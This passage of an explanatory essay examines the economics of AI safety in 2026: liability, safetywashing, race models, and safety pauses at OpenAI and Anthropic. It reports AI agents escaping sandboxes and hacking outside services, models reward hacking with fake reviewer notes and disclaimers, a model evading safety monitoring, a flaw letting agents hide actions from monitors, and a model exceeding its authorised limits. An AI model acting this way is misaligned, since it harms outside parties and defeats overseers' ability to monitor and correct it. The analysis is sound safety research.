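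Customers may also benefit from a model that harms other people. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the victim was another company, and the public kept using ChatGPT. A model that helps a customer design a pathogen may serve that customer very well. Zuckerberg's definition of alignment offers little protection here, since the problem is a model that shares the user's goals. He has to rely on the "legal and safety boundaries" he mentions separately. On biological and chemical risks, he says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". That could work for small incidents, but the first example might be a catastrophe.

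Market pressure may not fix a flaw that hurts customers if the model hides it. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer bad habits, since they might have learned to evade detection. Commercial pressure to stop cheating could make a model honest, or it could make the model better at hiding its cheating, and customers who can't tell the difference will pay the same in either case.

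Zuckerberg answers that developers risk "significant liability if their models cause harm". Liability gives a company a reason to prevent some of the harm to people who aren't its customers, because the company has to pay for it. Suppose a $30 million safety check would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of $50 billion in damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $50 million, so the check is worth buying. Without liability, the company would still save money by skipping the check, but full liability would make doing it the less expensive choice.

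But suppose the company has only $20 billion. It can't pay more than it has, so its expected loss is $20 million, and skipping the check is cheaper again. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters. It also requires someone to prove which model caused the harm, and it compensates people only afterward. Courts enforce liability and legislatures can change its terms, so Zuckerberg's argument relies on law as well as the market. Huang's view that new laws aren't needed assumes existing law makes developers pay for enough of the harm.

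Incentives also depend on what company heads believe about the risk. Huang told CBS in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A developer who agrees with him has no commercial reason to spend anything on preventing it.

Elon Musk has suggested letting rival companies test each other's models before release. This is a promising way to help the market, because a competitor has the skill to find hidden flaws and a motive to publicise them. It wouldn't help with flaws that all the companies share and would rather not discuss.

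### Safety tests that measure capability

If alignment helps sell products, companies also have a reason to describe ordinary improvements as alignment. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned about this in *Safetywashing* and proposed detecting it by checking whether models do well on safety tests simply because they are more capable.

The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, including maths, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differed most. That sum is a model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Llama-3 70B, one of the best models, scored 4.58, and a model with half a billion weights scored −7.56.

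Next they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety test, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. If five models rank the same on both lists except that the third and fourth swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. If their capability ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their safety ranks are 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the correlation is 30%. Ren and his co-authors call anything below 40% low. A negative value means more capable models do worse on the safety test.

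Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench looks much like another capability test. Alignment scores also correlated with the computing power used in training, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena. People prefer cleverer answers, so a developer can improve on these tests by building a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

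This suggests that some kinds of good behaviour come with capability, which somebody who shares Huang's view could take as good news. Helpfulness may well be one of them, but if so, safety research isn't what produces it. The failures that need research are those that persist or get worse as models improve, which can include failing to refuse harmful requests. The open model s1.1-32B, for example, became much worse at refusing them when it learned to reason.

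*Safetywashing* also found that intuition is unreliable for judging which tests correlate with capability. It recommends reporting the measured correlation for every new safety test. But a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that assigned scores at random would measure nothing and still have a correlation near zero. The models in the study are now old, so the individual figures matter less than the method.

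### Did work on human feedback speed up AI?

Some people who worry about AI complain that safety research has made it too useful too soon. Their main example is training on human feedback, which produced InstructGPT, a model that users preferred to the much larger GPT-3. Paul Christiano, who worked on this training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in his early 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

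Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expects problems when people can no longer judge the consequences of those actions. But researchers needed a working version before they could study where it fails or build improvements, such as AI assistants for the human judges. Few people would have worked on fixing the method before anyone had tried it.

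He also thinks the effect on the pace of AI was small. He believes imitating good human answers works nearly as well as feedback training, and that companies would eventually have adopted feedback training because it is useful. Delaying it might have hidden how capable the models already were and made progress more abrupt once people found out. He compares avoiding such work to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them. His wild guess was that his own work had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days.

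A critic in the comments replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect similar to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more of the credit to the free, convenient chat window and to improvements in the underlying model.

The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early chatbot for Bing, which behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". Gwern guessed that Microsoft had built Sydney with the next best training method, and the comparison would be useful if that guess was right. Another commenter suggested comparing two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with full feedback training. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. OpenAI may also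 have changed other things between the two.

The two sides disagreed more about the importance of the effect than about its size. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by 2 to 5%, which he thought could bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, which would increase the one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks. These are all guesses, and feedback training was only partly responsible for ChatGPT.

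Christiano's argument that others would have done the work anyway also applies to the work's benefits. When a commenter pointed this out, he replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. That is reasonable, but it means the harm from hastening AI matters too, and he accepted that one has to weigh the benefits against that harm.

If either side is roughly right, this piece of safety work slightly sped up the whole field. Huang would presumably welcome that, but anyone who thinks capability is already improving faster than control would welcome it less.

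### Choosing what to speed up

One response is to treat the order in which technologies arrive as something people can influence. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* credits him with the idea and explains that people typically use it to argue for speeding up progress that reduces risk and slowing progress that increases it.

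Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea further in *Differential technology development* (2022). They point out that efforts to make innovation responsible have mostly looked at one technology at a time, although one technology can reduce the risks of another or replace it. Their model is low-emission energy, which governments could favour to reduce the harm from producing electricity without stopping people from using it. They suggest that governments and other research funders consider such interactions, and they think the approach may be especially promising for synthetic biology and AI.

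The idea has a long history. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar rule in 2023. He calls it d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, among other things. The rule is to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines and more secure software, while avoiding protections that give a central authority more power. It helps people decide what to build faster, whereas Bostrom's rule also covers what to slow down.

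In his letter, Zuckerberg shares Buterin's suspicion of central power. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others raise. He argues that if everyone has a highly capable AI for cybersecurity, it will find and fix flaws, making everybody's systems more secure. But an AI that can find a flaw can also help an attacker use it, so the result depends on whether defenders install the fix first. Anthropic tries to favour defenders with filters for Opus 5 that allow searches for flaws only in source code, but this restriction still blocks some honest defenders.

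Choosing between technologies is easiest when advancing one doesn't advance the other. Improving solar panels doesn't improve coal plants, for example. But feedback training made language models both better behaved and more attractive to investors, and anyone applying Bostrom's rule to feedback training in 2017 would have had to predict both effects. The method in *Safetywashing* could help afterwards, by showing whether a safety test measures more than capability, but funders can't use it to predict what a research project will lead to.

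Automated safety research has the same problem. Chen and his co-authors have published the software that runs their agents so other developers can use it to align their own models. The agents try to raise scores on whatever tests they are given, so a developer could replace the safety tests with tests of maths or programming.

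## What have safety pauses and delays cost so far?

AI developers stopped or postponed their own work for safety reasons more than ten times in 2026, so there is now some direct evidence of how much time and money safety takes. Many of these interruptions followed a single incident.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services without authorisation. When OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, it shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The news prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised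 access to real computer systems.

### What stopped, and for how long

Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Models often run code and use tools at this stage, so they can do damage long before release.

| Developer | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April | Restarted with new checks |
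| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks after the July break-in | Resumed under tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Until some time in August | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August |
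| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | 27 days from 7 August | Released on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | Still an example of a held-back model on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Due to start in January |

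The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 affected a finished model and needn't have delayed the training of the next one. Meta's delay of Muse, which Zuckerberg mentioned in September, also held up a product.

OpenAI's first pause was partial. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company reviewed its research workloads one by one, and that some resumed while others needed changes first. Smaller training runs continued while the largest one waited. OpenAI was still holding back some small experiments when the largest run restarted.

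OpenAI slowed Astra for a separate reason. On 7 August it announced early evidence that the model might have reached the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability, and it moved Astra into more secure research environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the announcement.

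The September pause began after a model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, some of which let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

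The pause also benefited people outside OpenAI. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that a lot of web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But 11 days was hardly long enough to establish whether OpenAI's systems are secure. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

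#### Anthropic's earlier interruptions

Anthropic made some of its largest sacrifices before the July incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one from February, when the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Engineers went back to a copy saved before it learned these habits.

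By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks a model could cheat on. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could have taught the model to hide its reasoning.

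Around the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. If each engineer spent two months on this, the total was about 25 person-years. Much of that time would otherwise have gone into features for customers, so losing it matters to Anthropic's revenue but is weak evidence of how fast its models improve.

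The latest delay is the longest with a stated length. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. It is too early to know whether the next model will arrive six weeks late, because faster work later could make up some of the delay.

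### Where the computing power went

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips. Leaving that many chips idle for two weeks would cost roughly $100 million, assuming they rent for $3 an hour each. Press reports in August put OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion every two weeks. That figure is unaudited, but it suggests OpenAI could easily afford the loss.

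OpenAI found other uses for many of the chips. The best evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which compares the company's chip allocations before and after the restrictions of 7 August. In the following week, the allocation to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about 25 of every 100 chips in this work. The restriction freed 15 of those chips, but 13 went to other models, so total use fell by only about 2%.

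Researchers had presumably put those chips on Astra because they thought that was the best use for them, so the restriction still lost them the difference in value between their first choice and their second. That loss could be large if the second choice was an older model with little room for improvement. The comparison also covers one week, and it starts after the July shutdown had already sharply reduced the computing power used for training. Even the chips still assigned to Astra between 20 July and 6 August were mostly used to test safety and security improvements.

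The substitution should worry people who want development to slow down. If a rule restricts one model but leaves the chips available, a developer can use them for another model that the rule doesn't cover. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions about pace should include what happens to computing power under new controls.

#### The bill for monitoring

Unlike a pause, monitoring continues for as long as a company trains and uses models. Like Anthropic's latest filter, OpenAI's new system starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

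OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers, meaning the computing a model uses to produce output. Monitoring ten weeks of work therefore takes about as much computing power as two more weeks of that work. Over a year, monitoring could easily be a bigger burden than the August pause was. The figure varies a lot between workloads and doesn't apply to pretraining, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI now develops models 20% more slowly. Altman said in August that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to monitoring and alignment research, according to the newsletter thezvi.

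### Did progress slow?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability index. The best score on it has been rising by about 15 points a year. If all progress had stopped for two weeks, the index would be lower by

15 × 14/365 ≈ 0.6 points

That effect is too small to detect, because Epoch's score for the same model can differ by nearly as much between editions. It listed OpenAI's o1, an older model, at 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in another. Some of OpenAI's most advanced training was stopped for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. Even if the whole field had lost those 25 days, the index would be only about one point lower. If the whole field had lost Anthropic's six weeks, it would be 1.7 points lower.

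The real effect is probably smaller, since rivals kept working and OpenAI kept most of its chips busy. But a stable index isn't evidence that the pauses didn't slow progress. The best score rises only when somebody releases a better model, so a delay in training may not show up until months later. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Astra's release in September is therefore weak evidence that the pause caused no delay. GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer loss. OpenAI had planned to release it a month later, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

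A delay in one part of the work may not delay the release. Suppose a model needs two more weeks of training and five more weeks of security work, and both can happen at the same time. Pausing the training for two weeks wouldn't delay the release, because the security work would still finish last, but pausing the security work for two weeks would delay it by two weeks. Outsiders don't know which work was holding Astra up.

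Business figures, such as OpenAI's own count of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, show no sign of damage so far. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported at the end of September that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That would be a large jump from the $40 billion reported in August, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Neither revenue figure is audited, and both describe sales of models that OpenAI had already finished, so losses from a delayed model would come later.

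OpenAI said in September that "Safety does not stand in the way of progress" and that safety lets progress go further. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) conceded that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Both could be true if a slower release now prevents a bigger interruption later, although that benefit, unlike the delays, is still a forecast.

#### What the delays may have prevented

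Anthropic has some evidence that a delay can prevent worse trouble. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating, the kind of flaw that the April freeze was meant to remove. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave nearly as badly.

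This supports Anthropic's suspicion that checking its environments prevented more serious incidents. But the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it can't show what Anthropic's ordinary mix would have done without the freeze. The freeze didn't prevent the July incidents. Anthropic says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings and other flawed environments went undetected.

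Anthropic's deliberate delays may also have cost less than emergency ones. The owners of the environments spent April testing and repairing them, while OpenAI had to shut down a service in July and then work out which research could safely resume. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an outside commentary, Anthropic's later pause of its riskier environments probably cost much more than halting evaluations, but was smaller than OpenAI's pause.

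### A safety case before each training run

OpenAI now wants to make some of these improvised stops routine. On 28 September it proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, a written argument with evidence about the risk. Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines apply earlier, during training, and don't cover the model's later use inside or outside the company.

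The argument has to cover whether training rewards the right behaviour, how the model is contained and how it is monitored. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should clean up their training data, penalise cheating and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, because hiding it from them helps keep it readable. Containment includes using copies of the model from partway through training to look for ways to escape. Monitoring includes tamper-proof records and automatic pauses.

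Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. Managers responsible for a run would also be responsible for its safety case, which would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

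Giving several people a veto makes it less likely that a danger is overlooked, but more likely that a harmless run is stopped. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly block one safe run in 20, independently. The chance that all three approve a safe run is 0.95³, or about 86%, so about one safe run in seven would be held up. Real reviewers read the same evidence and talk to each other, so they would hold up fewer safe runs but be more likely to miss the same danger.

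Altman has acknowledged that safeguards like these are costly and will slow progress. A team may lose little time if it gathers its evidence while preparing a run, but it may lose months if it has to invent a new test because the old ones no longer work. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

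The proposal also leaves the decision to people inside the company. A chief scientist has good reasons both to avoid a disaster and to want the next model. A performance review might shift that balance a little, but an outside reviewer with no stake in the release would shift it more.

OpenAI has improved its ability to stop its models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research team to have built its own off switch. A fast, selective stop should disrupt less work than the July shutdown, which affected far more than the agents that had caused the trouble.

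### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists once paused a promising line of research before any accident had happened, and the pause ended long ago. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria, where it could multiply.

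Scientists appear to have respected the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait.

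The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It began relaxing them within about three years, as researchers gained experience and the feared harms didn't appear. Industry grew quickly in the meantime. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that it had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982.

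The seven-month pause evidently didn't stop biotechnology from growing, but the guidelines that followed did hinder researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to produce human insulin took its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England because it needed stricter containment than it had at home. Genentech built its insulin genes chemically instead of copying them from human cells, which let it avoid the strictest rules.

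Restraint was probably easier for biologists in 1974 than it is for AI companies. No company was selling a product made with recombinant DNA, so a scientist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery but not customers or investors. Public funders provided most of the money and could enforce the rules, and scientists in many laboratories were asked to stop at the same time. There was some commercial interest, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974. Altman and Brockman have cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

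The biologists could also relax their rules because three years without an accident were evidence about the next experiment. A weakened laboratory bacterium was much the same organism in 1979 as in 1976. This reason may not apply to AI developers, who replace their models every few months with more capable ones. A good record with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one.

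## Can one developer afford to go slower than its rivals?

The biologists who put off recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 all stopped at about the same time, so none of them fell far behind the others. An AI developer that pauses alone can fall behind. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by four weeks and delays its next model by six weeks. The rival then releases first, and the public gets the best available system only four weeks later than it would have, which hardly matters to the field. But the developer has lost first place, and it may lose customers, recruits and investors too.

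Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the whole field were delayed by the same six weeks, it would barely show on Epoch's capability index.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

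A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader picks safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Cutting corners therefore pays only if

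s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the second team prefers to undercut it.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is at most 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the top two teams are exactly level, safety falls to zero, even if they dislike each other only slightly.

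Armstrong and his co-authors then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
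| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, this is because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more opponents.

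Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams in their model are safest when no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. AI developers know a lot about each other's capabilities because they publish test scores with every release, which customers rely on to choose a model.

Reducing enmity is easier to imagine. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model and proposes that firms promise in advance to share part of any enormous profits, so that losing the race would hurt less. But a developer who thinks a rival is reckless, or fears what a foreign government would do with the technology, may mind losing just as much even if it gets a share of the profits.

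### How well the race model fits AI companies

In the model, all safety work slows a team down. But some safety work makes a product more useful, such as stopping an agent from faking its results, and a leader can do that work without losing any of its lead. The argument applies only to the remaining safety work.

The model also makes the doubtful assumption that every team knows how dangerous its corner-cutting is. A team as confident as Jensen Huang that AI won't end the world would see no reason to take precautions against that, however far ahead it was. The model may therefore underestimate the risk in races between teams that disagree about the danger.

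It also has one finish line and no customers, courts or regulators. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds. Safe teams spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe teams risk a disaster that harms only them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public discovers a team's carelessness and refuses to buy its products.

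The chance of exposure can change the result. Suppose skipping precautions makes a firm twice as fast, and firms share the market in proportion to their speed. Two careful firms get half each, while a careless firm competing with a careful one gets two thirds. If exposure would leave the careless firm with nothing, it does better in that round than a careful firm would only when the chance of exposure is below 25%. This calculation ignores the money saved on precautions, the prize at the end and the risk of a disaster. Cruise lost its robotaxi permits through roughly this kind of exposure. AI developers can take more risks because outsiders find it harder to check their work.

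*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race of this kind. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less likely when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and playing a game is very different from running a company. Still, the results fit the idea that a developer with a comfortable lead can put more effort into safety than one with a rival close behind.

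### When cheaper safety pays for more speed

Robert Trager and co-authors found in later models that reducing the burden of safety on developers may not lower the risk, because competitors can use the savings to go faster. Suppose a developer needs ten weeks of safety work to bring the risk of a serious accident down to a level it will tolerate, and better tools cut this to six. The developer could still work for ten weeks and release a safer model, or it could release four weeks earlier at the old level of risk. If its rivals have the same tools and choose speed, it will be under pressure to do the same. Automated safety research could also save time without making anyone safer.

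*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a somewhat more hopeful answer. It models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, while a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises over time. The risk depends on how far the more capable firm is above that threshold. Faster safety progress makes the firms more likely to keep to a safe pace, but they may keep racing even when safety improves almost as fast as they can develop.

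At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so neither firm would gain by changing course alone. The firms could then be racing only because each expects the other to, and a credible promise might be enough to slow them both. Racing is no longer an equilibrium when risk is high, but it is the only outcome when risk is low and a further condition holds about how much the firms care about the future. Company heads who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore also disagree about whether restraint can last.

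### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds companies up. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three are competing for. Each laboratory counts only its own share of that loss but keeps the full advantage of arriving early.

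The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing laboratories finish it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. When one laboratory adopts the rule alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

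The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions rather than findings, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories will choose to put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows how fiercely companies would have to compete for such a race to make sense to them, but not whether real companies do.

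The common rule is also much stricter than "slower" suggests. In Gan's model, the time T in months depends on x, the share of computing power that goes to capability research:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Halving the share from 50% to 25% adds only about four months, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. By this formula, a period of 69 months requires a share of about 0.06%. At that share, the laboratories would almost stop capability research and spend years learning how to make AI safe. No head of a leading developer has proposed anything close to that.

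Delay helps in this model only because safety knowledge builds up over time. If it didn't, going slower could just mean living with dangerous systems for longer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why racing leaves researchers with less of that knowledge by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. If companies develop AI twice as fast, each generation of models lasts half as long before the next one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work.

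### From a pledge to pause to a call for rules

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for its own development, and dropped an unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version does not require a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to Armstrong's result that a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. The pledge is therefore weakest when rivals are level, which is when risk is highest in Armstrong's model.

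The next push came in July, when employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its argument that society "may need the option to buy time", so that people can deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise the technology better. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories wanted government support for an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It is easier to sign a request for those tools than a request to slow down.

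Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and asked companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved as badly. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

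Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on making it safe. His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading developer gives outside experts ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
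2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. The second step needs governments, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also suggests checkpoints. If a model reached a certain capability, its developer would have to show that the model had certain safety properties before going further.

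Altman promised outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay a "right path forward", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body. It would test the most advanced models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk also endorsed the essay. Anthropic rents a lot of data centre capacity from him, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

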